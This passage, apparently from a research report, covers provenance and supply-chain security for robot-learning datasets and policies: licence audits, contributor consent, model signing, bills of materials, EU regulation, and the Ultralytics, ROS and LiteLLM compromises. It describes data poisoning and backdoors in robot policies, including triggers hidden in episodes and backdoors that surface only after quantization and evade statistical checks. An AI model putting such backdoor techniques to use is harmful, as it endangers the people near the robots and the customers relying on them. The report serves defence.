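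No single licence covers the robot data. Chen's audit lists "source-specific terms", so a user has to look up the terms for each of the 23 entries. Some entries share a source. Jaco Play, TOTO and Berkeley Cable Routing each appear twice, once as training data and once as an evaluation set, though RoboJev used both entries for training.

Later corrections and removals are hard to trace. RoboJev's list identifies each dataset but not its version. If a laboratory withdrew its recordings from Open X-Embodiment, nothing would remove them from RBM-1M, and a user of RoboJev would have to notice the change and work out whether it affected the copy used in training. *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance* also criticizes Open X-Embodiment for lacking a proper archival index, which leaves people to find it mainly through papers, project pages and word of mouth. The collection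 was built to help laboratories train on each other's data, which it does well, at a time when few of them were thinking about sabotage.

### Audits of text, speech and video

Other fields have had much larger audits. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of researchers and legal experts, traces datasets by hand through papers, websites and earlier versions. Its 2023 audit, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Longpre, Mahari et al.), examined more than 1,800 text datasets and found licence omission rates above 70% and error rates above 50% on popular hosting sites.

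A second audit, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* (2024), covered nearly 4,000 datasets. Fewer than a third had a restrictive licence, but more than 80% of the source content in widely used datasets carried a non-commercial restriction. A dataset with a permissive licence can therefore contain material with stricter terms. If robot data follows the same pattern, the first row of the RoboJev table deserves the most suspicion, because nobody is likely to investigate a dataset that already has a licence.

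It is unclear whether anyone has audited robot data on this scale. Chen traced the inputs of one model, and Cadene and colleagues counted downloads, episodes and robot types across the hub, but neither tracked licences across the field. *HubEgo-100K* (Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues, 2026) includes a smaller comparison with 12 other datasets of human or robot manipulation. Three of those have no reported licence and three forbid commercial use.

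The initiative's method would also need some changes. An auditor of text datasets can often find a paper or an original website. Many SO-101 uploads have only a short hub page, so the auditor would have to write to the contributor, who may use an anonymous account and may no longer work on robots. Checking that the recorded actions match the stated robot would require someone who can interpret the data itself.

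### What good documentation contains

HubEgo-100K is one of the best-documented recent datasets in this area. It consists of 10,124 hours of video that 12,227 people recorded with head-mounted phones while doing manual work such as wiring, sewing or repairing engines. The videos show no robots, but Hub Labs, the company that made the dataset, published it in the LeRobot format for robot learning.

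Amirian and colleagues include a datasheet, a standard set of questions about a dataset's purpose, contents, collection, processing, uses and upkeep. The tables that come with the videos are more useful for tracing. They list each episode's date, phone model, contributor code, original recording code, and start and end times within that recording. A user who finds a bad episode can therefore find all the others cut from the same recording or made by the same person.

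The datasheet lists some weaknesses. A model wrote the task descriptions, and no human audited them. Hub Labs has not released its software for selecting and labelling episodes, or the footage it removed, so outsiders cannot repeat the selection. The datasheet comes from the company that collected the data and wants people to use it, so the parts that nobody else can check warrant caution.

Research groups working with people and robots need to record further details. In *Curate, Connect, Inquire*, Zhou, Modak and colleagues (2025) describe a report template they developed at the University of Texas at Austin. It follows the FAIR principles that data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Researchers record the robot's model and sensors, the experimental conditions, what participants did, and how the team processed the data and checked its quality. They deposit the dataset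 in a university repository that gives it a permanent identifier, so the link still works after a student leaves or the laboratory's website closes.

Seven datasets had gone through the system when the paper appeared. Researchers have to fill in the template themselves. That is reasonable for a year-long study but a lot to ask of a hobbyist with thirty recordings. Community uploads will have good records only if the recording software fills in most of the template.

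Robovast, the testing framework behind *Replicable Simulation-Based Robot Validation through Provenance*, shows that provenance can be recorded automatically, at least in simulation. It uses PROV, a standard vocabulary with three basic categories: entities (things such as maps or videos), activities (events such as test runs) and agents (the people, programs or robots responsible). The software links these as it works, for instance connecting a video to the test run that produced it, and that run to its map and robot settings.

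The developers applied this to 4,000 runs of a simulated Turtlebot 4, a small wheeled robot, and obtained a graph of 307,127 linked statements. Users can search the graph for each scenario's failure rate and the files needed to repeat that scenario. Of the 290 failed runs, 80 came from eight configurations in which the robot started too close to a wall. Without the link between results and settings, someone might have blamed the navigation software for all 290 failures.

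People still had to enter the authors, licences and map details by hand, and the developers had to invent some terms because robotics has no agreed ones. The developers knew of no earlier study that modelled provenance for robotics data. A real arm would be harder to document than a simulated robot because calibration, wear and lighting matter. But LeRobot already handles much of the relevant information when it records an episode, including the robot type, cameras and frame rate, so adding the software version and calibration file should be feasible.

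Many dataset pages on the hub also have a "Croissant" label, which refers to a common metadata format that lets different programs find and load a dataset. The hub generates the Croissant file automatically, mostly from the dataset's page and its data tables. The file contains the name, description, account, file locations and columns, and repeats whatever licence the uploader chose. It is useful for finding datasets and checking their structure, but the automatic version does not record which earlier datasets an upload was copied from, which instructions a model rewrote, or whether the people in the videos consented. The pooled SmolVLA copy has the label too, and its users still face all the difficulties described above.

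### Consent from people in the recordings

The provenance of a training video includes who appears in it and what they agreed to. *SmolVLA* describes community recordings made in places ranging from academic laboratories to homes. Some of the dataset names, such as toffee_to_hand_1 and so100_bi_giveme5, suggest that a person's hand is visible. Hugging Face's recording checklist advises contributors to keep human limbs and bodies out of view. It gives image quality as the reason and does not mention consent, but following it would also protect privacy.

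Hub Labs paid the contributors to HubEgo-100K, and each contributor agreed that AI and robotics developers could train on the recordings. The company collected the data commercially and did not run the project as an institutional human-subjects study. The standard datasheet questions include one about whether people can withdraw their consent later, but the HubEgo datasheet omits it.

Bystanders are a harder problem because 83% of the footage comes from workplaces. Hub Labs uses AI models to check one frame every two to six seconds for children, other people's faces and private text. It cuts out the relevant footage with a five-second margin, and withholds the whole segment if a face or text appears in only one sampled frame. Sampling can miss brief appearances, since a face visible for one second has a 50% chance of being in a sampled frame if the interval is two seconds, and about 17% if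 it is six.

Removing faces also leaves some questions about consent unresolved. The collection has 415 hours from hair, barber and nail salons. Some of that footage presumably shows customers' hands or hair, but the datasheet describes agreement only from the workers who wore the cameras. It also doesn't mention employers, whose workshops and methods are visible in the recordings.

University teams have found workable approaches on a smaller scale. Zhou, Modak and colleagues advise asking for separate consent for each type of data. In one study, the researchers released anonymised heart and skin measurements but published only excerpts and themes from group discussions, because a full transcript might have revealed who was speaking. In another, all but one participant agreed to the release of their unblurred video. The CODa dataset team removed recordings of passers-by at their request.

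Such a removal deletes only the copies the team controls. HubEgo's licence allows anyone to copy and adapt the videos, and removing a video from the hub would not change a model already trained on it. The contributor codes make removal easier because they connect all of one person's episodes, but they also make that person easier to identify. Someone who recognises a single workshop can find the contributor's other recordings and their dates. Hub Labs could reduce this risk by keeping the codes in a private table and giving users only episode numbers, but then a laboratory could not check for itself which episodes share a contributor.

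### A malicious episode with perfect paperwork

An auditor checks a record against something else, such as an original upload, a script or a saved file. This works for the missing SOAR licence, the inaccurate release notes and the vanished community datasets because each case has something to compare. An auditor would find nothing wrong with the hobbyist's blue-mug episodes, because all their paperwork, including the licence and consent form, could be accurate.

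Good documentation might help an attacker. Laboratories prefer uploads with steady cameras, clear task descriptions and complete metadata, all of which a patient attacker can easily provide. If curators come to treat a completed datasheet as a sign of safety, they may inspect well-documented datasets less closely than poorly documented ones.

Requiring a verified identity would deter some attackers. To prepare for the others, a laboratory can test whether its records would let it trace the damage from an attack. It can pick one contributor at random and try to list every episode from that person, every edited copy of those episodes and every checkpoint trained on the originals or the copies. This should take minutes if account names, revisions and training lists are in one table. For the SmolVLA corpus, the laboratory would have to compare folder names across several collections and ask other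 laboratories what they had downloaded.

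## Signatures, bills of materials and the EU Cyber Resilience Act

A company that sells robots should be able to do this tracing before anything goes wrong, and EU law is beginning to require some of the preparation. Suppose a company sells a small robot arm that clears cups from café tables. It fine-tuned SmolVLA on 450 of its own episodes and the hobbyist's 50, and didn't notice the blue mug in five of the hobbyist's episodes.

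### A record for one robot arm

The company could keep the following record for every version of the policy it ships. The company and its numbers are invented, but the base checkpoint and its revision are real.

| Item | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | lerobot/smolvla_base, revision 3326b10; a SHA-256 hash of every file |
| Its own dataset | 450 episodes; revision and hashes; the operator and arm for each episode |
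| The hobbyist's dataset | 50 episodes; account, dataset name, revision, licence and hashes; location of a local copy |
| Changes to the data | Episodes left out, with reasons; old and new wording of each rewritten instruction |
| Training code | LeRobot version, lock file, settings, random seed and type of graphics card |
| Finished checkpoint | A hash of every file; the signature; who approved the release |
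| Tests | 200 trials with their objects, lighting and starting positions; the results; the hash of the tested checkpoint |
| Delivery | Serial numbers of the arms that run this version; any conversion to a smaller format |

If a customer reports that an arm knocked over a cup, the company can look up the serial number, find the checkpoint and trace it back to the fifty outside episodes. Without the hash beside the test results, someone could test one checkpoint and ship another.

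Much of this information is already on the computer that did the training. The smolvla_base repository, for example, includes a 21 kB file of training settings. But public records often omit the details that identify a version. Hugging Face's *Model Card for smolvla* is the page for one user's fine-tuned checkpoint. Its metadata lists the base model and the dataset (arsenxeno/record-test) but gives no revision or hash for either.

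### Pinning a revision

Pinning means requesting an exact revision instead of the latest version. The company should store the revision's full identifier, since 3326b10 is only its first seven characters.

Bandit, the code checker that LeRobot's developers had set to ignore their pickle code, also has a rule about pinning, *B615*, which warns when a download from the hub doesn't name an exact revision. It also flags named versions such as "v1.0", because someone who controls the repository can attach that name to other files. The rule's examples cover Hugging Face's general download functions but none of LeRobot's own, so a clean result wouldn't prove that a robot project pins every download.

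Pinning protects the company from later changes, including a stranger taking over an abandoned account name. It gives no protection if the first download was bad, for example if the company pinned a checkpoint from an imitation account it found in a search. Pinning also holds back corrections, so someone has to review new revisions from time to time.

Contributors to the hub can sign individual changes to a repository. Git, the version-control system behind the hub, checks who may upload a change but not whether the author's name on it is genuine. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains how to sign changes with a key and register that key with an account, so that the hub marks the changes "verified". Revision 3326b10 has this mark, which is useful evidence that the change came from someone with a registered key. The mark is not evidence of the model's quality, and an intruder who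 took over the account might be able to register their own key.

### How model signing works

A signature on the model itself lets the company check the publisher without relying on the hub's account system. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, has a standard for this. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a format that works with several kinds of keys. The usual choice is Sigstore, a public signing service that replaces a long-lived secret key with a short-lived certificate. For the cup-clearing policy, the process would be as follows:

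1. The company puts every file in the release into one folder. The signing tool calculates a hash of each file and writes a list of file paths and hashes.
2. An employee or the training server logs in with a company identity. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties this identity to a new key and expires soon afterwards.
3. The tool signs the list with the key.
4. Sigstore records the signature and the certificate in a public log.
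5. The company publishes the signature file beside the model.
6. Before loading the model, the robot's computer hashes the files again and compares them with the list. It then checks the signature, the log entry and the signer's identity, and refuses to load the model if any check fails.

For files $f_1,\dots,f_n$ with paths $p_1,\dots,p_n$, the list and its signature are

$$m = \{(p_i,\ \mathrm{SHA256}(f_i))\}_{i=1}^{n}, \qquad \sigma = \mathrm{Sign}_k(m)$$

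where $k$ is the private key. If someone changes a file, its hash no longer matches the list $m$. If they change the list to fit, the signature $\sigma$ no longer matches the list. According to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, users can still verify the model after the certificate has expired, because the publisher supplies proof that the signature is in the log.

The identity check in the last step is easy to overlook, but without it a robot would accept an impostor's model, because anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature in their own name. IBM's *Signature verification* tells users of its Granite language models to check that the signer's identity is one particular IBM email address, confirmed by IBM's login service. Users need to get such an address from somewhere other than the model's page, since an impostor could copy that page too.

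An insider with access to the company's signing identity could sign a malicious model. The signature would appear in the public log, so the company could discover it, but only if somebody was watching the log. Sigstore's developers therefore go too far when they write that the log prevents a rogue insider from releasing models as if the company had signed them.

The signature also has to cover more than the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes attacks through templates and other supporting files that publishers often leave unsigned. A robot policy has similar files, such as the statistics that convert the network's outputs into joint positions. Signing the whole folder prevents an attacker from making the arm overshoot by altering these statistics instead of the weights.

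A file's signature can be checked no matter where the file was downloaded. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026), a proposal for securing AI packages, treats this as a gap, because Sigstore's log shows who signed a file but not which site distributed it. For model weights, being able to check a copy from any site is mostly an advantage. If Hugging Face had signed the SmolVLA base model, a user could check whether the unofficial copy from qualiaadmin had been altered.

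Signing is less settled for datasets. The OpenSSF format can include them, but Sigstore's developers describe dataset signing as a later extension. Since the tool only hashes files, a company could probably sign a dataset folder now. But a signature on a pooled dataset would show who assembled it, not who recorded its episodes. Showing who recorded them would require each contributor to sign their own upload, which few hobbyists will do unless LeRobot signs uploads automatically.

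### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA is the largest known user of the OpenSSF format. Its *Model Signature Verification* states that it signs every model in the NGC Catalog, its own download site. This doesn't establish that copies of its robot models on the Hugging Face Hub are signed. IBM's *Granite 4 bets big on small models* states that IBM signs all its Granite 4.0 checkpoints on the hub, although IBM still calls the feature experimental. The signing tool, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), is labelled "alpha", meaning that it is at an early stage of development.

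No one appears to have publicly announced an OpenSSF signature on a major open robot checkpoint or dataset. The repository for the SmolVLA base model contained no signature file about four months after Hugging Face uploaded the model. Hugging Face may have added one since, but a company that fine-tunes SmolVLA will probably have to rely on a pinned revision and its own hashes.

Signatures also do nothing if nobody checks them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), which examines how servers fetch large models, finds that publishers have begun signing models but that checking the signature at download is still manual. An existing tool automates the check on servers, and a robot maker could build the same check into the arm's startup program. Hashing the 907 MB SmolVLA weights for this check should take only seconds on an ordinary computer.

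*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) looked for provenance checks in real code. It started with 16,977 models on the hub that a security database had flagged, and found 3,757 of them in use in public code. It then analysed 1,156 Python files from 817 projects for recurring patterns and found no sign of provenance checks. This is strong evidence that checking isn't routine, although a search for recurring patterns can miss a few careful developers, and people who use flagged models may be less careful than most.

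### Converted and retrained models

The company may want the policy to run on a small computer inside the arm. Quantization makes this easier by storing each weight with fewer bits, but it produces a new file that the original signature doesn't cover. In *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded repositories on the hub with models in GGUF, a format mainly used for running language models on ordinary computers. Two had no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything an outsider needs to repeat the conversion and get the same bytes.

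The information was missing partly because GGUF has no field for the software environment used to make the file. In a smaller trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai couldn't reproduce any of the standard 4-bit files from the published details. After they supplied two missing settings, they reproduced seven of eight files on a computer with an Intel-type processor and five of eight on one with an ARM processor, the type used in many robots. Better records would therefore solve much of the problem. One compiler setting also removed the differences between the computers they tested, with almost no loss of quality.

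A dishonest converter could put a backdoor in the smaller file and sign it under their own name, and the signature would be valid. Repeating the conversion would expose the tampering, but an approximate comparison might miss it, since Liu and Tsai found that a targeted change to the weights could evade their statistical test. The company's simplest option is to do the conversion itself, record the settings and sign the result. It should also rerun its tests on the smaller file, because an attacker can design a full-precision model whose harmful behaviour appears only after an honest conversion.

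Nobody can check fine-tuning in the same way, because training the same model twice on the same data usually gives slightly different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that a matching hash can't show that a checkpoint came from the training process its record describes. If the company writes that it used 500 episodes, a customer has to trust that figure. *AIBoMGen* (2026) partly addresses this with a training platform that writes and signs the record while the model trains. This gives a developer less chance to edit the record afterwards, but the customer then has to trust whoever runs the platform.

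### Bills of materials for datasets and models

A software bill of materials is a machine-readable list of a product's components. When someone reports a flaw in a package, a company can search its lists for products that contain that package. The two main formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, originally covered software and now also cover AI.

CycloneDX has component types for data and for machine-learning models. SPDX 3.0 adds two sets of fields, called profiles. The AI profile covers a model's type, training, limitations and safety assessment. The dataset profile covers how the data was collected and processed, and its known biases. It also has a field for sensors and their calibration, which suits robot recordings. A separate SPDX entry can record that a model was "trained on" a particular dataset.

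The main entries for the cup-clearing policy could look like this in CycloneDX. The company would also list its own 450 episodes. The hashes are shortened, and the dataset's hash is the hash of its file list.

```json
"components": [
  {
    "type": "data",
    "bom-ref": "outside-cups",
    "name": "hobbyist/cups",
    "version": "b41d7e0",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "9f2c..."}]
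  },
  {
    "type": "machine-learning-model",
    "name": "cup-clearing-policy",
    "version": "1.2",
    "hashes": [{"alg": "SHA-256", "content": "70ae..."}],
    "pedigree": {"ancestors": [{
      "type": "machine-learning-model",
      "name": "lerobot/smolvla_base",
      "version": "3326b10"}]},
    "modelCard": {"modelParameters": {
      "datasets": [{"ref": "outside-cups"}]}}
  }
]
```

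The "pedigree" entry names the base model, and the "datasets" entry refers to the hobbyist's recordings. If someone later discovers a problem with her dataset, a program can find every model whose bill of materials lists it.

This depends on developers filling in the fields, and most don't. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted the labels on 1,922,385 models on the hub. Only 29.6% named a base model and 7.1% named a training dataset. Some models may have no base model to name, but every trained model has training data. LeRobot users may do better than average, since the fine-tuned SmolVLA checkpoint with no revisions named both its base model and its training dataset.

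Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an automatic tool to create bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads each. Every bill had the required structure because the tool produces it. Information about limitations, environmental impact and responsible use was often missing. The study measures how much a tool can extract from public pages, not how many developers publish bills of materials. *AIBoMGen* discusses adoption but reports only that it remains limited, which it attributes to low awareness, immature tools and the manual work involved.

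To fill the gaps, *AIGen* (2026) combines training logs with text from a language model to produce an SPDX document. The logs are good evidence of which dataset a training run used, but the language model's guesses are not, so a company should mark the fields the model filled in and have a person check them.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that incompleteness is not the only problem with bills of materials. *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2025) summarises a 2024 discussion among 12 practitioners from nine companies. The companies required bills of materials from their suppliers mostly to satisfy government rules, and had no clear way to use them or practical way to confirm that they were correct. The group was small, but its complaints would apply more strongly to a list of datasets, because a customer can at least take a program apart to look for its packages.

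In May 2026 the G7 (2026) published minimum elements for AI bills of materials, written by the member countries' cybersecurity agencies with the European Commission. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's note, stresses that the guidance is voluntary. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance*, the G7 document calls a bill of materials "not sufficient" by itself and recommends connecting it to vulnerability scanners and security advisories. Those connections would help much more with a flaw in LeRobot's code than with a poisoned dataset, because no widely used public list of poisoned robot datasets appears to exist. For ordinary software, CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced older US guidance in July, with support from agencies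 in many other countries.

In May 2025, American, British, Australian and New Zealand agencies published *AI Data Security*, joint guidance on training data. It advises organisations to track where data came from, verify it with hashes and digitally sign trusted revisions. The company's record would satisfy most of this advice.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act asks of the company

The Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security rules for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU that can connect to other devices or networks. The arm is such a product, and the company is its manufacturer. The Act entered into force in December 2024. Its reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, and most of its other duties start on 11 December 2027.

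Article 13 requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence so that third-party components, including free and open-source software that isn't sold, don't compromise the product's security. The Act's recitals suggest checking whether a component gets regular security updates, looking for it in vulnerability databases and running extra tests. A quick search of those databases would have turned up the pickle flaw in LeRobot.

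A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must also tell whoever maintains it. If the manufacturer writes a fix, it must share the relevant code or documentation with the maintainer. The company therefore couldn't repair the policy server on its own robot arms without telling the server's maintainer about the flaw.

Annex I requires the manufacturer to produce a software bill of materials in a common machine-readable format, covering at least the product's top-level dependencies. The manufacturer doesn't have to publish it, but authorities can ask to see it. Annex I also requires the manufacturer to fix security flaws without delay and to have a policy for receiving reports about them. The manufacturer must normally handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected lifetime if that is shorter.

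Article 14 sets the deadlines for reporting. When the company learns that an attacker is exploiting a flaw in its arm, it has to send an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. For severe security incidents, the first two deadlines are the same, but the final report is due a month after the fuller notification. The reports go to a national response team and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The duty also covers arms sold before the Act's main rules apply.

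The 24-hour deadline applies only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the flaw, so a demonstration by researchers doesn't trigger it. Based on what is publicly known, the LeRobot flaw would not have triggered it. A backdoor in the policy probably would if somebody used it, since the Act defines a vulnerability broadly as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit. But the 24 hours start only once the company realises that the arm's behaviour was an attack, which won't happen if its technicians attribute the broken cups to poor training.

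#### Whether weights and datasets are components

The Act defines a component as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system, and software as the part of such a system that consists of computer code. It mentions neither model weights nor training datasets. LeRobot and PyTorch are clearly components. A safetensors file contains only numbers, so a lawyer could argue that it isn't code, although the arm can't work without it. The dataset is further from the definition because it is never integrated into the arm.

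On a narrow reading, the company could submit a bill of materials that lists its software packages and omits both SmolVLA and the hobbyist's recordings. That reading is a poor reason to omit them, because the manufacturer must assess the security risks of the whole product, and Annex I requires it to protect the integrity of data as well as programs. An assessment that ignored the file controlling the arm's movements would be hard to defend. If European Commission guidance explicitly named weights, honest companies would know to include them, and doing so would cost them very little.

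#### Lighter duties for open-source stewards

The Act places fewer obligations on people who share software for free. A hobbyist who uploads a dataset without a commercial purpose has no duties as a manufacturer. An intermediate category, "open-source software stewards", covers organisations that give sustained support to free software intended for commercial use. Under Article 24, stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with authorities and report exploited flaws in software they help to develop. They are exempt from fines under the Act, whereas manufacturers can be fined up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

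Hugging Face might be LeRobot's steward, or its manufacturer if it supplies the library as part of its business, which depends on how it makes money from LeRobot. Under the Act's recitals, hosting other people's software on an open repository doesn't by itself count as supplying it, so the Act doesn't make the hub responsible for each upload. Most of the legal responsibility therefore falls on the company that sells the arm. This is reasonable because that company earns the money and knows where the arm will work, but it is also the furthest from the original recordings.

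### Poisoning in the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation

Two other EU laws address poisoning and corruption more directly. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have suitable measures against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amendment has moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. A cup-clearing policy is not automatically high-risk, so the company has to check the amended text, including its treatment of machinery. The Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and machines to collect evidence of changes to their software. It explicitly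 covers data, which avoids some of the Cyber Resilience Act's uncertainty about weights. But protecting a checkpoint from corruption after installation does not remove malicious episodes from the data it was trained on.

### What each tool would catch

The table assumes that the company runs each check before it trains on a dataset or loads a model, and rejects anything that fails.

| Tool | Altered file | Impersonated publisher | Poisoned episode from a real contributor | Backdoor placed by the real publisher |
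|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned revision | Yes, if the change came after pinning | Only if the impostor took over the address after pinning | No | No |
| Hash from a separate trusted source | Yes | Yes, if the real publisher supplied the hash | No | No |
| Signature from the expected identity | Yes, if the change came after signing | Yes, unless the impostor controls the real signing identity | No | No |
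| Bill of materials | Only if it contains trustworthy hashes and someone compares them | No | No, but it helps find affected models afterwards | No, but it helps find affected robots afterwards |

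## Compromised software packages compared with compromised robot models

Signatures, pinned versions and bills of materials come from ordinary software, where developers have years of experience with real attacks. These include attacks on the Ultralytics vision package in 2024 and the Robot Operating System in 2019, both of which many robots use. In both cases the developers could withdraw the suspect files and publish clean ones within days. Doing the same for a poisoned dataset or a backdoored checkpoint would be much harder.

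### The poisoned Ultralytics releases

Ultralytics publishes a Python package for running its YOLO models, which find objects in camera images. Robot builders use it widely. Schneier (2024) reports in *Ultralytics Supply-Chain Attack* that the package had almost 60 million downloads when an attacker got malicious code into it.

Like many projects, Ultralytics used GitHub Actions, a service that automatically tests code, builds the package and uploads it to PyPI, the main public site for Python packages. In early December 2024, a GitHub user opened two draft pull requests. Wiz's *Ultralytics AI Library Hacked via GitHub for Cryptomining* explains that the pull requests exploited a flaw similar to one already reported in another Ultralytics repository. The attacker used the flaw to alter a cache, a store of files that the build reuses to save time. Ultralytics' own build system then produced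 version 8.3.41 with added code that downloaded a cryptocurrency miner.

*Ultralytics PyPI Package Compromised Through GitHub Actions Cache Poisoning* (Gooding, 2024) mentions user reports that the code on PyPI differed from the code on GitHub, and another user's complaint that the processor was running at 100%. The next release, 8.3.42, was supposed to fix the problem but was also malicious. By 5 December, both versions were gone from PyPI and Ultralytics had stopped its automatic releases, according to TechTarget's *Ultralytics YOLO AI model compromised in supply chain attack*.

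The attacker then published two more malicious versions, 8.3.45 and 8.3.46, using an upload token that Ultralytics had not revoked. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the malicious packages were available for over 12 hours.

Users could recover by reverting to 8.3.40 or upgrading to a clean release. OSV's *PYSEC-2024-154* (2024), the machine-readable advisory, lists 8.3.47 as the first fixed version. It also lists 8.3.43 and 8.3.44 as affected, although PyPI counts only four malicious releases. This is probably an error, but it did little harm because it only made users replace two more versions. Ultralytics later split its publishing process into separate stages, according to NewReleases' *pypi ultralytics 8.3.48*.

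### New signing keys for ROS

The Robot Operating System (ROS) is a set of open-source libraries and tools for writing robot software. In 2019, an intruder broke into the server that built ROS 1 packages from source code. According to gerkey's *Security issue on ROS build farm*, the intruder had enough access to take the private signing key and put packages in the public repository. Users would have had no way to recognise a malicious package, because its signature would have been genuine.

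The announcement doesn't cover how Open Robotics, which ran the server, noticed the intruder. Its staff believed the intruder got in through a flaw in a plugin for Jenkins, the program that managed the builds. They found no sign that the intruder had done anything beyond trying to use the server's processors, but could not rule out that packages had been altered.

Open Robotics took the server offline, set up a new one with a new key, and rebuilt every package for four ROS releases from source. This took about a week and a half. Open Robotics moved most older releases to a separate site without rebuilding them and left users to judge the risk. For ROS 2, the newer generation, it changed the key but not the packages, according to its *Key rotation for ROS 2 apt repositories*.

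Each user then had to add the new key and delete the old one. Ubiquity Robotics, a robot maker, told its customers in *ROS GPG Key Change* to do this on both the robot and the workstation. Curt (2019), in *Was the ROS gpg key supposed to change?*, describes a server that stopped updating, whose owner had to work out whether the new key was genuine. Users could easily forget to delete the old key because keeping it broke nothing, but a computer that still trusted that key would accept any package signed with it by someone who had stolen it.

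In its hurry, the team published the replacement key with a default lifetime of two years, as Scott and nuclearsandwich explain in *Post-mortem*. When the key expired, robots and workstations again had trouble installing and updating packages.

### LiteLLM and the compromised security scanner

LiteLLM is a Python package that lets a program use many language models through one interface. Its developers checked their code with Trivy, an open-source security scanner also commonly used by companies at the 2024 meeting summarised by Rahman and colleagues. Attackers compromised Trivy on 19 March 2026, according to Datadog Security Labs' *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026). PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that this exposed an upload token, which led to malicious releases of LiteLLM and another package, Telnyx.

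The malicious LiteLLM releases, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, appeared on 24 March and stole passwords and keys. Willison (2026) points out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that just installing 1.82.8 was enough to trigger the theft. Integrity360's *When security scanners become the weapon* reports that a security researcher found the malware about an hour after publication, when it accidentally created so many processes that it crashed the researcher's computer. PyPI quarantined the package within hours.

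LiteLLM's developers paused new releases while they checked their publishing process. In a statement quoted in METU's *LiteLLM Suspected Supply Chain Incident*, they said that users of the official container image were unaffected because the image pins its dependencies. Everyone who had installed a malicious version needed to replace the stolen credentials as well as the package. A robot builder's stolen credentials could include a Hugging Face token that allows uploads to a popular dataset.

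### Build attestations and SLSA

A build attestation is a signed record that links a finished file's hash to the source code and build process that produced it. The main framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). Level 1 requires a record of how the file was built, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign that record. Level 3 adds protection between builds, including the safeguard Ultralytics lacked, which prevents one build from corrupting a cache used by another.

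PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) describes how attestations helped investigators. The attestations showed that versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42 had come through the project's normal build, so the malicious code had to be in the source repository or the build process. Versions 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 had no attestations and no matching activity in the repository, which pointed to a stolen upload token.

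Installation tools could use the same evidence to block suspicious packages. A tool that refused any Ultralytics release without an attestation would have blocked 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 but accepted the first two malicious versions. Cesarano and Monperrus cite the LiteLLM attack as an example of a legitimate build system producing malicious files with valid signatures, but PyPI reported an exposed token, which suggests the attack did not happen that way. The first two malicious Ultralytics releases are a better example.

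A training platform like AIBoMGen's could issue similar records for robot policies. But an attacker who controlled the training computers could get a valid attestation for a poisoned run, as Cesarano and Monperrus warn.

### Source code, weights and repeatable results

Investigators could find the malicious code in Ultralytics because they could read it, and OSV's advisory links to the relevant line of downloads.py. Developers can't read a checkpoint this way, although they can watch the episodes in a dataset. Reading source code is not a complete defence, since the practitioners in Rahman and colleagues' report considered human review error-prone and had no reliable way to recognise malicious changes.

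Repeatable builds help when nobody knows what to look for. Let $s$ be the source code, $e$ the build environment and $B$ the build process. If the build is repeatable, an independent person can run it again and check whether

$$\mathrm{SHA256}(B(s,e)) = \mathrm{SHA256}(\text{published file})$$

If builds are repeatable, a mismatch between a published package and one rebuilt from the same source means that something was introduced after the source stage, as happened at Ultralytics. With repeatable builds, Open Robotics could have compared its rebuilt ROS packages with the old ones and found out whether the intruder had changed any.

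Training usually fails this test even when nobody has interfered. Computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the result. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics card does many additions at once and may combine them in a different order each time. The differences build up over thousands or millions of training steps. An investigator therefore cannot tell from a different hash whether sabotage occurred.

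Cesarano and Monperrus suggest separating the repeatable steps from the training. For the cup-clearing policy, an outsider could repeat the conversion of the recordings to the LeRobot format and the final conversion to a smaller file, and compare the hashes for each. Only the training between them would need an attestation. This is practical and would catch tampering in the conversions, but training, the step that creates a backdoor, would still have no independent check.

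Another suggestion is to repeat the training and test whether the new model is statistically similar to the original. This comparison may expose a crude substitution, but not a backdoor that leaves normal performance unchanged. If the second run uses the same poisoned episodes, both models may have the backdoor. Hardware that certifies its own operation could make attestations harder to forge, though nobody yet uses it at the scale of the largest training runs.

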